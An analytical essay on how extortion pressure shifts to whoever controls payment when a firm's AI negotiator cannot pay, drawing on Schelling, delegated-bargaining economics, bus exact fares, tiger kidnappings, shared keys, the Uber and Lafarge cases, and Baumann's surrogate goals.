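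## How pressure moves to whoever holds the resources

Schelling warned that commitments by contract tend to "shift the locus and personnel of the negotiation". A firm that lets its AI negotiate but not pay makes this shift deliberately. A stranger who can't get $50,000 from the negotiator will look for somebody who can send it. That may be the firm itself, which can always give the negotiator the power to pay.

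### Restoring the power to pay

Once the stranger holds the files, the firm must either pay him $50,000 or lose $200,000 when he publishes them. An administrator could connect the negotiator to the firm's bank account in a few minutes. This would be a renegotiation, and a stranger who expects it is bargaining with the firm's directors through the negotiator.

The firm might try to rule this out by signing a contract that obliges it to give a charity $200,000 if it ever pays an extortionist. But the charity, like the third party to the house buyer's bet, would do better to cancel the contract for a small sum than to hold out and get nothing. If the charity accepts $20,000, the firm spends $70,000 in all, much less than publication would cost.

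Schelling explained the weakness by distinguishing a "transfer cost" from a "real cost". The $200,000 penalty is a transfer, because the charity would gain whatever the firm lost, and the two can agree to cancel it. A real cost, such as the expense of a long journey to find the third party, benefits nobody, so no agreement can remove it. Schelling suggested betting with several people, since bringing them all into the negotiation might cost too much. He also imagined institutions that would hold such contracts as a business and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

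*Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) explains why the problem is so general. A contract of this kind changes an opponent's behaviour only by committing its owner to something she would regret doing when the time came. At that point, she and the third party can cancel the contract and share what they save. If cancelling costs nothing and both can see what the opponent has done, the contract has no effect on the game, even if the opponent could read it from the start.

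The contract can survive if the third party can't see the opponent's move. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's example, a responder receives either a low or a high offer. Her contract charges her a fee if she accepts and one unit less if she rejects. A low offer is worth 1 to her, so the discount is just enough to make her willing to reject it. After a low offer, she and the third party would both gain from new terms that had her accept and pay an amount between the two fees. But he can't see whether the offer was low. If it was high, she was going to accept it and pay the full fee anyway, so he may suspect that she only wants a lower fee and refuse. A proposer who foresees this makes a high offer.

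The charity has no such reason to be suspicious. A firm that keeps to its contract pays no extortionist and owes the charity nothing, whether or not anybody has threatened it. Any fee for cancelling the contract is therefore a gain for the charity, which doesn't need to know whether the threat is real. Keeping third parties uninformed doesn't help the firm here, and Gerratana and Koçkesen also found a simple game in which it doesn't help.

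Renegotiation also takes time. Bester and Sákovics (2001), in *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, studied a seller who can bargain with a buyer face to face or send an intermediary. The intermediary can interrupt the talks to get a new contract from the seller, but this delays the sale. Bester and Sákovics found that the cost of the delay preserves part of the commitment, and that the seller always gains by delegating if the players are patient enough. The gain is smaller in markets where people can search for trading partners more efficiently. Gabrielsen and Roth (2004), in *Delegated bargaining and competition*, read the result as saying that delegation keeps some benefit as long as renegotiation has any cost.

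This helps someone selling a house more than someone facing extortion. A seller benefits from even a slightly higher price, but an extortionist who is only slightly discouraged still makes his threat. In the earlier model, if every demand reaches a controller who gives in half the time, the threatener expects to gain 35 from a demand of 100. He would stay away only if waiting for the firm to restore the power to pay cost him more than 35. A week's delay might cost a kidnapper that much, because he has to hide and feed a hostage. A thief with a copy of some files sets his own deadline and can wait for the next board meeting.

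### Where a threatener can turn

When an AI negotiator cannot pay or concede, the threatener has three other options. He can pressure the controller or the principal instead, leave the firm alone and threaten somebody else, or keep harming the negotiator for some purpose other than getting money from it.

If the threatener goes elsewhere, the split has done what the firm wanted, though someone else becomes the victim. If he pursues the controller, the firm may be worse off than before, because a controller can be a person with a home address and a family.

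The threatener's choice depends partly on what he has already done. Before he breaks in anywhere, he has no reason to prefer one firm's money to another's. Afterwards he holds files that only one firm will pay to keep private, so he has a strong reason to find someone there who can pay. In the model, he loses 20 if a threat fails and gains 40 on average if it reaches a controller who gives in half the time. He would therefore spend up to 60, the difference between the two and more than half of the demand, to identify and reach the controller.

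Whether pressure moves to whoever holds the resources also depends on how much money is locked away. Bus robbers and bank robbers both faced employees who could no longer hand over the cash, but they reacted very differently.

### Exact fares on New York's buses

Robberies and assaults of bus drivers in the United States increased fivefold between 1963 and 1968, according to *Robbery and Assault of Bus Drivers*. Drivers carried cash to give change. In May 1968, a robber shot a driver in Washington, and eight days later another driver there was murdered. The city's bus company soon stopped giving change, and many other cities followed. Passengers had to bring the exact fare and put it in a locked box. Like the negotiator, the driver still dealt with the public but had nothing to give a robber.

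*The Impact of Police Activity on Crime* (Chaiken, Lawless and Stevenson, 1974) reports that bus robberies in New York rose from almost none in early 1968 to 67 a month just before the city introduced exact fares in August 1969. In every month after that, there were 7 or fewer. The Stanford Research Institute found a similar drop in 15 cities, where monthly robberies fell by 98% on average.

Subway robberies, meanwhile, had been increasing at 46% a year before the change and increased at 92% a year after it. A transit policeman told a reporter that men who used to hold up buses and taxis were now robbing the subway's change booths.

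Chaiken and colleagues thought he was only partly right. Outside the period when bus robberies were common, subway robberies grew by about 56% a year from 1965 to 1971. They fell below this trend during the wave of bus robberies and returned to it after exact fares came in. Some people who would otherwise have robbed the subway had apparently switched to buses in 1968, then went back after the fare change. Other bus robbers seem never to have robbed the subway, because bus and subway robberies together were above the trend during the wave. Subway robberies later rose by only a fraction of the fall in bus robberies, so exact fares probably prevented many robberies outright.

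The argument relies heavily on that 56% annual trend, which Chaiken and colleagues admitted they could not explain. They also looked for a move from buses to taxis and found marginal evidence at best.

However many robbers moved, they turned to subway passengers and token booth clerks, who had no access to the bus fares. They did not turn to the bus company employees who emptied the fare boxes. A robber who wants a modest amount of cash has no reason to care whose it is. A subway passenger yielded about $50 on average and a token booth about $150, and both were easier to reach than the inside of a bus depot.

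An extortionist who writes to thousands of firms can likewise move on when one firm's negotiator can't pay him, because the next firm's might, and finding the first firm's finance officer isn't worth his time. Separating negotiation from payment makes the first firm safer, but the others receive more of his attention. Chaiken and colleagues cite Richard Danzig's remark that an official in charge of buses, subways and taxis together might never have agreed to exact fares on the buses, because part of the cost of crime moved to other people. An insurer that covers firms with and without this separation would also have to consider the losses it shifts between them.

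Protecting some targets can also protect others for a while, though. In April 1965, after a murder on a train, New York put police on nearly every subway train and station between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Robberies of transit staff and property during those hours fell from 23 in the first quarter to 3 in the second. During the rest of the day, when there were no extra police, they fell from 22 to 2. Chaiken and colleagues called this a "phantom effect" and attributed it to robbers' uncertainty about where and when the new officers were working. The effect lasted about eight months, and by the last quarter daytime robberies were back up to 11.

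Firms without a split might also receive fewer threats for a while if extortionists heard that many negotiators could no longer pay but didn't know which ones. This would last until an extortionist got one of these firms to pay and told others. A fall in threats soon after firms adopt the split would therefore be a poor guide to its lasting effect.

Exact fares removed one reason to attack drivers, the money, but assaults continued for other reasons. In Oakland, the bus company recorded 25 physical assaults on drivers in the first four months of 1974. Its officials thought that assaults had become less severe but no less frequent. In Los Angeles, a series of attacks on drivers and passengers in October 1973 nearly caused a strike. The attackers weren't after the fares, so these attacks don't look like a new form of robbery. Some came from passengers' quarrels, and officials saw the problem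 come in waves.

Someone who can't get money from an AI negotiator can still flood it with messages, feed it false prices or try to make it reveal what it knows. They might also knock it offline and demand $50,000 from the firm's directors to restore it. The negotiator could not pay, but the firm would still need it to buy steel.

### The families of key-holders

Bank vaults hold far more money than fare boxes, so some criminals target the people who can open the vaults. In a "tiger kidnapping", a gang seizes the family of an employee who has keys or codes and sends the employee to fetch the money. The name comes from how the gang stalks its victims beforehand.

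The best-known case is the robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast in December 2004. Armed men abducted two employees and their families on a Sunday, one family on the edge of the city and the other about 20 miles away, according to the official report extracted in The Irish Times' *International Monitoring Commission*. Both men worked in the bank's underground cash centre and held keys, according to Crime+Investigation's *Northern Bank Robbery*. On Monday they went to work and behaved normally. They let the gang in after their colleagues had gone home at 6 p.m., but first one of them had to carry £1.2 million out in a sports bag, hand it to a gang member around the corner and go back to the vaults. The Irish Times' *IRA emerged as chief suspect in #26.5m Northern Bank robbery* puts the total stolen at £26.5 million and the size of the gang at up to 20.

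In 2009, a gang held a Bank of Ireland employee's family hostage and threatened to kill them unless he robbed his own branch. The Jerusalem Post reported that he took about €7 million, in what was then the largest robbery in the Republic of Ireland. Most robberies of this kind there, known as tiger kidnappings, had brought in less than €1 million.

In both cases the bank's locks worked, but the gang coerced the people who were authorised to open them. A firm whose negotiator cannot pay relies on the same kind of barrier, and anyone authorised to pass it can be coerced by a criminal who knows where she lives.

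Tiger kidnappings are rare enough that a few cases can change the picture. In 2013, Ireland's justice minister gave parliament police figures for companies that had signed up to a set of kidnapping protocols, as the Oireachtas (2013) recorded:

| | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 (to November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger kidnappings | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

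These numbers are not quite firm, and they leave out companies that had not joined the protocols. Three years earlier, according to the Oireachtas' *Crime Levels* (2010), the minister's predecessor had corrected the figure for 2007 to 1, not 5. Still, the numbers make it hard to accept an Irish politician's remark, quoted in AXA XL's *Tiger Kidnappings*, that such crimes were happening "at a rate of almost one per week", unless the politician was describing one bad month.

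Northern Ireland, with a smaller population, had many more tiger robberies. The Irish Times' *Latest in string of similar 'tiger' robberies* gives 37 for 2003 and a number in the low forties for 2004. Criminals also target controllers who aren't bank managers. The victims there included a security guard, a warehouse worker and a post office employee whose branch criminals had already robbed six times that year. One gang took tobacco worth about £1.5 million.

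### Did better locks cause the kidnappings?

Many people in the security business think that when one target is protected, criminals move to whoever else can hand over the money. The crime correspondent Conor Lally gives the fullest account of this in *Staff with access to cash can improve their security*. Irish banks improved security at their branches, he writes, and even a simple buzzer on the door deterred most armed raiders. The gangs turned to the vans that delivered cash, and in the first months of 2005 they robbed one almost every week. The police then put known robbers under intensive surveillance, at a cost of more than €20 million, and the van robberies almost stopped. The gangs next turned to tiger kidnappings, in which they took hostages, often an employee's family, to force the employee to hand over cash.

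The order of events fits the Irish figures, which rise from 1 case in 2005 to 4 in 2006. But Lally offers no count of his own, and he notes that paramilitaries in Northern Ireland had invented the method. They were using it about forty times a year before the surveillance in the Republic began. Irish gangs may have copied a technique they could see working across the border, and they might have done so whatever locks their own banks had. Lally's account also doesn't easily explain the drop from 7 cases in 2011 to 1 in 2012, unless ordinary robbery of Irish banks suddenly became easier.

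Grandjean (1990), in *Bank Robberies and Physical Security in Switzerland*, tested the idea more directly. He compared 152 banks robbed between 1979 and 1985 with 152 that were not. Some banks had both put their tellers behind bulletproof glass and secured the staff entrance with cameras, guards or card readers. Robbers working in groups attacked these well-protected banks 13 times and took hostages beforehand in 5 of the attacks. They attacked the other banks 80 times and took hostages beforehand in 4.

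Hostage-taking was therefore a much larger share of the robberies at well-protected banks, 38% against 5%, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Grandjean nonetheless saw little evidence that protection had caused it, because the number of hostage cases was about the same in both groups. In his view, the glass and the guards stopped ordinary hold-ups but didn't affect the number of kidnappings. He may be right, but equal numbers of cases mean equal risk only if there were equally many banks in each group, and he doesn't say how many had both forms of protection. If only a minority did, each of them ran a higher risk of a hostage-taking than an ordinary bank. A West German study of 900 bank robberies, which he quotes, reported a possible shift towards hostage-taking that had never reached alarming proportions.

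Grandjean did find that robberies shifted towards less protected banks. In 1979, almost half of the banks in his sample had no screens for their tellers, and those banks suffered 58% of the robberies. By 1985, only a quarter had no screens, but they suffered 39% of the robberies. Unscreened banks' share of robberies had gone from slightly more than their share of banks to more than one and a half times it. He found no clear shift to post offices or railway ticket offices, probably because they were poor substitutes. The average robbery brought in 120,000 francs at a bank, 28,000 at a post office and 12,000 at a railway station.

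Australian banks also improved their security. *Target Hardening of Banks in Australia and Displacement of Robberies*, by Clarke, Field and McGrath, used records from 1979 to 1989 and found little evidence that robbers had moved to other states or to softer targets such as pharmacies and petrol stations.

Many criminals give up when one route is blocked, some pick an easier target of the same kind, and a few go after the person who controls the money. Those few are the most capable, take the most money and do the worst harm. A firm that adopts the split because it receives hundreds of crude email threats may well see most of them disappear. But if it holds enough money to attract a patient gang, its finance officer may become a target.

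Some of the criminals who give up may never have considered security. Grandjean cites interviews in which 34% of West German bank robbers admitted that they had known nothing in advance about the security of the bank they robbed. Such robbers are unlikely to look for a key-holder's home. They discover the glass screens when they arrive, and they often fail. Robberies at Swiss banks succeeded more than 89% of the time without screens and less than 37% of the time with them. An extortionist who hasn't heard of the split would fail in the same way, but he would already have the files.

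### Cryptocurrency and shared keys

Someone who controls her own cryptocurrency is both principal and controller. She can move the money from her phone, and no bank can stop or reverse the transfer. *Tiger Kidnapping*, an article in the security trade magazine Circuit, mentions cases of criminals targeting such holders for kidnapping, and adds that anyone with authority to transfer money is at risk. A negotiator with no access to her wallet would not protect her from this, because her attackers would coerce her directly instead of writing to the negotiator.

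One response is shared custody, in which a wallet requires signatures from two or more people. Banks have long had an equivalent. RANE's *Ireland The Latest Tiger Kidnapping Trend* (2006) advised businesses to require two employees to open secure areas, and put this ahead of its other recommendations. But such a rule would not have stopped the Northern Bank robbery, because the gang had taken the families of two key-holders hostage.

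If, in the model, every demand reaches both key-holders and each independently gives in half the time, the chance of payment falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the threatener's expected gain falls from 35 to 5. If threatening a second person costs him more than 5 extra, he makes no threat. This is a large improvement for a firm facing threats by email. But if he holds hostages and each key-holder gives in nine times out of ten, the chance of payment is 0.81 and he expects to gain about 72, before paying for the extra kidnapping. Shared keys therefore work best against threats that the key-holders might have resisted anyway. Independence is also an optimistic assumption, since a frightened key-holder is likely to telephone the other and beg.

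The Irish minister who answered questions in 2010 wanted banks to go further and make it impossible for an employee under duress to reach large amounts of cash. The employee would then be in the same position as a negotiator who cannot pay, which raises the question of whether criminals would instead threaten whoever can still open the vault.

### Blame follows the decision

In the cases so far, the threatener has picked a target who can pay. Angry people seem to choose in much the same way, even when they have nothing to gain. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2008) had students in Zurich play in groups of four with 20 points to divide. Player A could give everyone 5 points, or keep 9 and give 9 to player B, leaving the two receivers with 1 each. A could also make B choose between these splits. One of the receivers could then spend a point to take up to 7 points from the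 other players.

When A chose the unfair division himself, he lost 4.27 points on average and B lost 0.75. When A handed over the decision and B chose the same unfair division, B lost 3.96 and A lost 1.31. B's payment was the same in both cases, so the receivers were punishing the person who had made the choice, not simply whoever had more than they did.

Players in A's position understood this. 17% of them handed over the decision when receivers could not punish anybody, and 56% did when receivers could. Handing it over was then also the most profitable choice, earning A an expected 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for dividing the points fairly himself and 4.73 for dividing them unfairly.

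Under the split, the AI negotiates, but someone else decides whether to pay. If the experiment is a guide, people who dislike a refusal will blame whoever controls the resources, not a negotiator that visibly had no choice. The extortionist has little ground for complaint, but other people do. When a gang publishes a firm's files because the firm would not pay, the employees and customers whose details are in them will want to know who refused. A finance officer who expects to be blamed has one more reason to give in. The directors have a reason to leave the decision to her, just as A had a reason to leave it to B, and the threats will then be directed at her.

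Whoever holds the resources might prefer to leave the decision to a program with fixed rules. Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a measure of responsibility that counts how much each person's action raised the chance of the bad outcome and ignores luck. It explained the punishments in their experiments better than measures based only on outcomes or intentions did. By this measure, a player who lets a die decide keeps all of the blame, because a die can't be blamed. It is unclear whether people would treat a payment program more like a die or more like player B, the human delegate. If they treat it like a die, they will blame whoever wrote its rules, and anyone who wants the rules changed will go to that person too.

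## Ways to shield the controller, and what they cost

If publication would cost the firm $200,000, its controller, the finance officer, has a good reason to send the stranger $50,000. In the earlier model, the firm can lower r, the chance that a demand reaches her, or c, the chance that she then pays. The stranger stays away once r × c falls below about 0.21.

### Cutting off messages

Schelling argued that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home, and a kidnapper cannot collect a ransom if he can't contact anyone who would pay it. He suggested, as a "perhaps impractical" idea, that the law could require the immediate confinement of all the victim's interested friends and relatives. They would still have money and want to pay, but the kidnapper couldn't tell them where to leave it.

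Blocking outside messages to the controller also protects a firm by lowering r. This is easy to do if the controller is a program that reads only request forms, orders and delivery records, but it does nothing about threats the program might predict for itself. A finance officer is harder to isolate because she has a telephone and reads the news. If a gang advertises the stolen files on a public website, she can learn of the threat there, or from anyone else in the firm who hears of it.

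Being unreachable, like the split itself, deters a threatener only if he knows about it before he commits himself. Schelling remarks that being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good. Once a kidnapper has taken his victim, confining her relatives stops them from trying to save her.

Shielding also blocks messages the firm would want the controller to see. A supplier may need to warn the controller that a criminal posing as the supplier has asked for payment into a new account. The firm could let such warnings stop a payment but never start or redirect one. A malicious sender could then delay the firm's payments but couldn't get the controller to send him money.

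### Keeping to the agenda

A restricted agenda lets messages through but limits their subject matter. Schelling's tariff negotiators, for example, may discuss only cheese and cars. A controller that reads only request forms with no space for comments is restricted in the same way. A demand that mentions stolen files cannot reach it, so r falls.

Restricting the agenda may only delay a threat, because whoever sets the agenda can widen it later. Schelling expected an extortionist faced with a restricted agenda to wait for another opportunity. The stranger can likewise keep his copy of the files until the directors hold a meeting where they may discuss anything.

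The agenda also fails if the threatener can put his demand in permitted terms. A steel supplier who had the files could ask for an extra $50,000 on the next order, and the controller would see only a high price. But the supplier would still have to tell somebody why the price had gone up. Schelling noted that publicity may prevent threats that cannot withstand it. If the firm records every conversation with suppliers and tells them so, an identifiable supplier has reason not to make the threat. An anonymous stranger has less to fear from a recording, but he has no steel order in which to hide the demand.

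### Making the controller wait

A time lock keeps a safe shut for a set period, such as Friday evening to Monday morning, as Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks* explains. Before banks had time locks, burglars would find out which official set the combination, follow him home and torture him until he disclosed it. An old newspaper article in the archive Papers Past credits the inventor James Sargent with ending this method through his time lock. Even the official cannot open the safe while the lock is shut, so c is zero during that time.

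In 1876, Jesse James's gang ordered Joseph Lee Heywood, the acting cashier of a bank in Northfield, Minnesota, to open the safe. He insisted that its time lock made this impossible. According to the OCC, the US bank regulator, the safe was unlocked, but the robbers believed him and never tried the door, so they left with $26.70 instead of about $15,000. They also killed Heywood, which is the kind of harm a target may suffer when a threatener is not deterred.

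A time lock only delays access, which is a bigger problem for a kidnapper than for a thief with a copy of some files. Even kidnappers can wait for a while. The gang that robbed the Northern Bank held its hostages for at least a day, according to CBS News' *Gang Hits N. Ireland Bank For $42M*. The delay may still reduce c if a frightened finance officer uses it to talk to the police.

Whoever sets the lock can override it. Burglars who arrived at closing time could force the official to set it for midnight, and an administrator could shorten the delay in a payment system. The firm can largely prevent this by making any change to the delay wait as long as a payment would. Suppliers who already give the firm 30 days to pay would hardly notice a seven-day delay, but a supplier who wanted payment in advance might sell the steel to someone else.

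### Sharing control

Sargent also patented a double lock in 1868. In his application, which the Hagley Museum quotes, he wrote that burglars sometimes forced the only holder of a combination to open the vault, and that his lock could require two people to be present. It could also be set so that either combination would open the vault if one lock broke. A bank had to choose between keeping out a coerced employee and being able to get in if a lock broke.

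People who share control of digital money often try to get both advantages by requiring any two of three keys. The table shows the threatener's chance of getting enough signatures if he can reach every key-holder and each decides independently whether to sign.

| Signatures needed | Each gives in half the time | Each gives in nine times out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Both of two | 0.25 | 0.81 |
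| Any two of three | 0.50 | 0.97 |

If each person gives in half the time, requiring two of three key-holders to approve a payment is no better than having a single controller. The third key protects the firm if one key is lost, but it also gives the threatener another person to pressure. The rule helps when the key-holders are more stubborn. If each gives in one time in five, it cuts the chance of payment from 0.20 to about 0.10.

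*SoK: Cryptographic Key Recovery for Cryptoasset Custody and Financial Technologies* (Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State, 2026) reviewed 77 systems for recovering lost keys or the control they gave, and found the same difficulty. Measures that stop owners from being locked out also create new routes for abuse. If a firm has two careful key-holders but the administrator of its recovery service can replace both their keys, that administrator is also a controller, and a threatener needs to persuade only him. The review found only three user studies among the 77, so there is little evidence about how people run these procedures when they are frightened.

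Nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer made under duress. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) recommends dividing cryptocurrency keys between locations as well as people.

Schelling observed that assigning watchmen in random pairs protects them from threats as well as limiting bribery. A firm could improve its controls in the same way. Suppose six officers can approve payments, and each morning the firm draws the two who can sign that day. There are 15 possible pairs, so if a gang has seized the families of two officers, the chance that both are on duty is 1 in 15. This lowers r, because the gang doesn't know whom to approach, and requiring two signatures lowers c. The gang may do best to coerce whoever draws the names.

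### Fixed rules and the disguised invoice

A controller that pays only for delivered goods refuses every open demand for a ransom. Against such demands c is zero, however frightening the threat, though somebody can still change the rule.

Uber had a rule of this kind for its "bug bounty", a programme that pays researchers for reporting security flaws. In 2016, two hackers took the personal data of 57 million users, according to Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit upholds conviction of ex-Uber security chief in data breach cover-up* (2025). The security chief, Joseph Sullivan, and others paid them $100,000 through the programme. Courthouse News reports that the prosecution told the appeal court he had to raise the programme's $10,000 limit to do this. His lawyer replied that it was Uber's programme and Uber could authorise the payment afterwards. The court rejected that argument and upheld his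 conviction for obstructing justice and concealing a felony, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cases of Ex-Uber Officer, SolarWinds Offer Data Security Lessons*.

A threatener can also get round a fixed rule without changing it. Suppose the stranger invoices the purchasing firm $50,000 for "security consulting". A warehouse can't record the delivery of services, so the controller has to make an exception and pay for them if the supplier is on the approved list, an order exists and a member of staff has confirmed the work.

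The stranger now needs three false records and can't create any of them himself, but a director who wants to pay him can have staff create all three in an afternoon. The controller then finds that everything matches and sends the money. Under its rule, whoever can approve a consultant and vouch for his work now decides whether to pay, instead of the controller.

The French cement company Lafarge did something similar to keep a plant running in Syria in 2013 and 2014. Its executives created invoices with false descriptions for the intermediaries who negotiated with the Islamic State (ISIS) and other armed groups, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*. Law & Crime describes a sham "security consulting" agreement with one intermediary.

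A stricter rule, with no exception for services, would have stopped little of the money. The Department of Justice estimated that about $5.92 million went to ISIS and the al-Nusrah Front or was paid for their benefit. About $3.45 million of this bought raw materials from suppliers under ISIS control, so a controller that checked for delivered goods would have approved it. Lafarge's customers paid ISIS another $1.65 million, based on how much cement Lafarge sold, and Lafarge reimbursed them by lowering its prices. A controller that monitored outgoing payments would not have detected this. Only the monthly "donations", which totaled about $816,000 (14%), would clearly have failed the test.

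The armed groups would have used force to keep employees and customers away from Lafarge's plant if the company had refused to deal with them. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lafarge Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Provide Material Support* says that Lafarge's executives also asked ISIS to hinder competitors who imported Turkish cement, so the company was not simply a victim. The arrangement combined threats with ordinary commerce, and no rule about invoices could have separated them.

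Schelling's advice to bargainers explains why disguising an extortion payment is useful even when everyone involved knows the truth. He said that when an opponent is ready to concede, a bargainer should help the opponent reinterpret his earlier position so that it permits the concession. A firm that has sworn never to pay extortion can still make the payment if it is called a consulting fee, a bug bounty or a donation.

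The rule does help somewhat against a willing insider, because he must now falsify records instead of just approving a payment. He may go to prison for it, and his company may be penalized. Lafarge and its subsidiary had to pay about $778 million in fines and forfeiture. Some people who would pay openly won't forge a record, so c falls, though not to zero. The firm can lower c further by having someone who doesn't report to the directors confirm that consultants have done their work.

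Checking prices helps with goods. If the controller rejects any price more than 10% above market, the stranger has to sell the firm $500,000 worth of goods to collect an extra $50,000. That would stop most thieves, but a large supplier might sell that much steel anyway.

### Removing the option

Schelling points out that a member of a parliament whom others might pressure into accepting his second choice is safe if he can first vote to eliminate it. Once it is gone, nobody can threaten him into choosing it, and no colleague or administrator can choose it for him.

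A firm can't eliminate its ability to pay, because it has to buy steel. It can put some of its money into a trust that may pay only pensions, which makes c zero for that money as long as the trustees can't change the terms. It can also delete old customer records, so a thief has less to publish. These steps fail if the threatener can ask for something else, and the firm can't reverse them if it later needs the money or the records.

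Insurance can remove the firm's reason to pay while leaving it able to pay. Schelling suggested that a target who shares the risk with others beforehand may become so visibly immune that nobody bothers to threaten him. In the model, publication costs the firm 400 and the demand is 100. If a policy covers 350 of the damage, the firm loses only 50 by refusing, so it refuses. But the insurer would then lose 350, so it would rather pay the 100 itself, and it becomes the controller unless the policy forbids such a payment.

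### What limited authority costs in trade

All these measures make the firm harder to do business with. A negotiator that can negotiate only one order can't accept a discount on steel in return for buying pipes as well, and Schelling notes that a concession on some other matter is one of the main ways to compensate the other side. A negotiator that can't agree to anything has to send every proposal to the controller, and the firm's suppliers may stop making serious ones.

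How much the controller loses by this depends on which powers the negotiator lacks. Segendorff's *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation* (1998) explains why principals do better with "low-authority" agents, who cannot decide what their side does if talks fail, than with "high-authority" agents, who can. In the model, two nations negotiate through agents over what each will contribute to a shared benefit, such as lower carbon emissions.

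A high-authority agent who cares little about emissions makes failed talks worse for the other nation, which improves his own side's bargaining position. Both principals therefore send such agents, and both end up worse off. In Segendorff's example with identical principals, each gets a payoff of 1.3395 by negotiating in person, 1.3268 by sending a low-authority agent, 1.2781 if there are no talks and 1.2227 by sending a high-authority agent. Low-authority agents preserve about four-fifths of the gain from talking, but high-authority agents leave both sides worse off than having no talks. When Segendorff let the principals choose how much authority to give, each still gave its agent full authority to try to gain the bargaining advantage.

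This suggests that a firm loses little by keeping its negotiator from deciding what happens after talks fail, such as whether to sue a supplier or cancel its other orders. It doesn't show that the firm would also lose little by taking away the negotiator's power to agree to a deal, because even Segendorff's low-authority agents could make binding deals.

*Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* (Cai and Cont, 2001) gives a better idea of what a price limit costs. A seller hires an agent to bargain with a buyer and pays the agent a commission only on the amount above a minimum price. The buyer can see this, so the two bargain only over the difference between the minimum and what the goods are worth to the buyer. If the agent usually wins 40% of whatever is at stake and the buyer values the goods at 600, the price without a minimum is 240. With a minimum of 380, it is 380 plus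 40% of the remaining 220, or 468.

A buyer who values the goods at 300 now leaves without them, even though they cost the seller nothing in this model and a sale at any price would have been a gain. In Cai and Cont's main numerical example, the best minimum price raises the seller's expected profit from about 170 to 281, because higher prices more than make up for the lost sales. But 39% of negotiations fail, and about 16% of the total gain from trade disappears.

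A seller whose agent had no discretion could post a fixed price. With the same range of buyers, the best posted price is 475, which sells the goods about half the time and brings in 240 on average. That is 15% less than the seller gets from an agent with a minimum price, but much more than from an agent with no limit. A firm that gives its AI negotiator no room to haggle may lose less than it fears, at least when its buyers value the goods very differently.

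Cai and Cont found that when effort makes an agent a better bargainer, sellers should set lower minimum prices for more able agents, so that fewer deals fail. A firm with a very capable AI negotiator would want to give it more discretion for the same reason, but a threatener could then get more out of it.

Limited authority can also slow negotiations. In Kosterina's *Delegated Bargaining* (2021), an agent knows what a deal would cost to carry out and his principal does not. In each round, the principal decides whether to send the agent or negotiate herself, and she can't promise to keep sending him. The other side makes all the offers. In some equilibria, it makes one early offer that the agent accepts if the cost is low. After that, agreement comes slowly because the other side is willing to wait for a chance to deal with the principal directly. The agent benefits his principal only at the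 start, and she would do better if she could commit to using him throughout.

Kosterina also found equilibria in which the parties agree immediately, so delay isn't inevitable. But a steel supplier who thinks the purchasing director may take over the talks has a reason to hold back his offers to the negotiator. If the controller applies fixed rules and never bargains, he has nothing to gain by waiting, so this design may speed up trade as well as resist open demands.

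### Conceding in trade but not under threat

Ideally, the negotiator could make concessions in trade and refuse them under threat. But a threatener can phrase a threat as an offer. The supplier who has the firm's files might offer a "confidentiality package" with his steel for an extra $50,000, and a real security company might use much the same words to sell a real service. To tell them apart, the negotiator would have to know what will happen to the files if the firm declines, which the supplier is unlikely to put in writing.

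The firm does not need to recognise threats if it judges each deal as though the supplier could only sell steel or not sell it. Suppose his usual price is $100,000 and a rival charges $104,000 for the same steel. He asks for $150,000, including the package. The controller sees only the steel and the two prices, so it buys from the rival. The most the supplier could have got is just under $104,000, which he could have asked for without stealing anything. If he understands the rule, he has no reason to mention the files to the negotiator, though he may still threaten the directors.

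This rule doesn't protect the firm from threats to end the deal. Suppose there is no rival, and the steel is worth $150,000 to the firm. The supplier says he will stop delivering unless the price rises to $140,000. If he would rather sell at $100,000 than lose the customer, this is a threat by Schelling's definition, yet the controller accepts because the steel is still worth more than it costs.

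A negotiator that refused to yield to any threat of this sort could hardly do business. Schelling describes two projects that each cost 3 and are worth 2 to one party and 4 to another. If the parties discuss them separately, the second party pays for both. It can halve its costs by saying it will abandon both unless the first party pays for one. This is also a threat, because the second party would rather pay for both than have neither, but many people would call the result a fair division of the bill.

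The firm's exposure is therefore the gap between the supplier's usual price and the firm's best alternative. That gap is $4,000 with a rival supplier and $50,000 without one. Lafarge couldn't get raw materials for its plant without dealing with ISIS, so a controller that compared prices would have approved the purchases. Finding a second steel supplier would probably do the purchasing firm more good than training its negotiator to recognise threats.

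## Giving threats a harmless target instead

A firm that can't rule out paying an extortionist could try to make his threats harmless when they fail. Suppose everyone knows the firm's AI agent would pay as readily to stop the extortionist from burning $20,000 of his own money as to stop him from publishing the firm's files. If publishing would also cost him $20,000 in trouble and risk, he does equally well with either threat. If he threatens to burn the money and the agent refuses to pay, he burns it and the firm loses nothing.

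The agent's concern about burning money is a surrogate goal, an added goal meant to draw threats away from what the principal cares about. *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), traces the idea to unpublished work that Caspar Oesterheld did there in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later.

### Baumann's platinum sphere

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Baumann imagines Alice, who wants money but cares more about staying alive. Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays. Alice therefore changes her goals so that she also cares intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across exists. Bob can now threaten to make such a sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and he makes it, she will be horrified but still alive.

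Alice may still pay. Baumann wanted her to respond to threats just as before, and he accepted that extortionists would go on collecting money and might become more powerful. He aimed only to remove the harm done by threats that fail.

Baumann chose such an odd object because it almost never turns up by itself, so it won't distract Alice from her other goals. The surrogate goal also has to be separate from those goals. If she chose "prevent murder", Bob could threaten both at once by threatening to kill her. He might also threaten to kill her and create the sphere, to put more pressure on her. Baumann therefore suggests making her dislike of the sphere grow with its size, so that Bob can increase the pressure by threatening to create a bigger one instead. Burning money already works this way, since Bob can always threaten to burn more.

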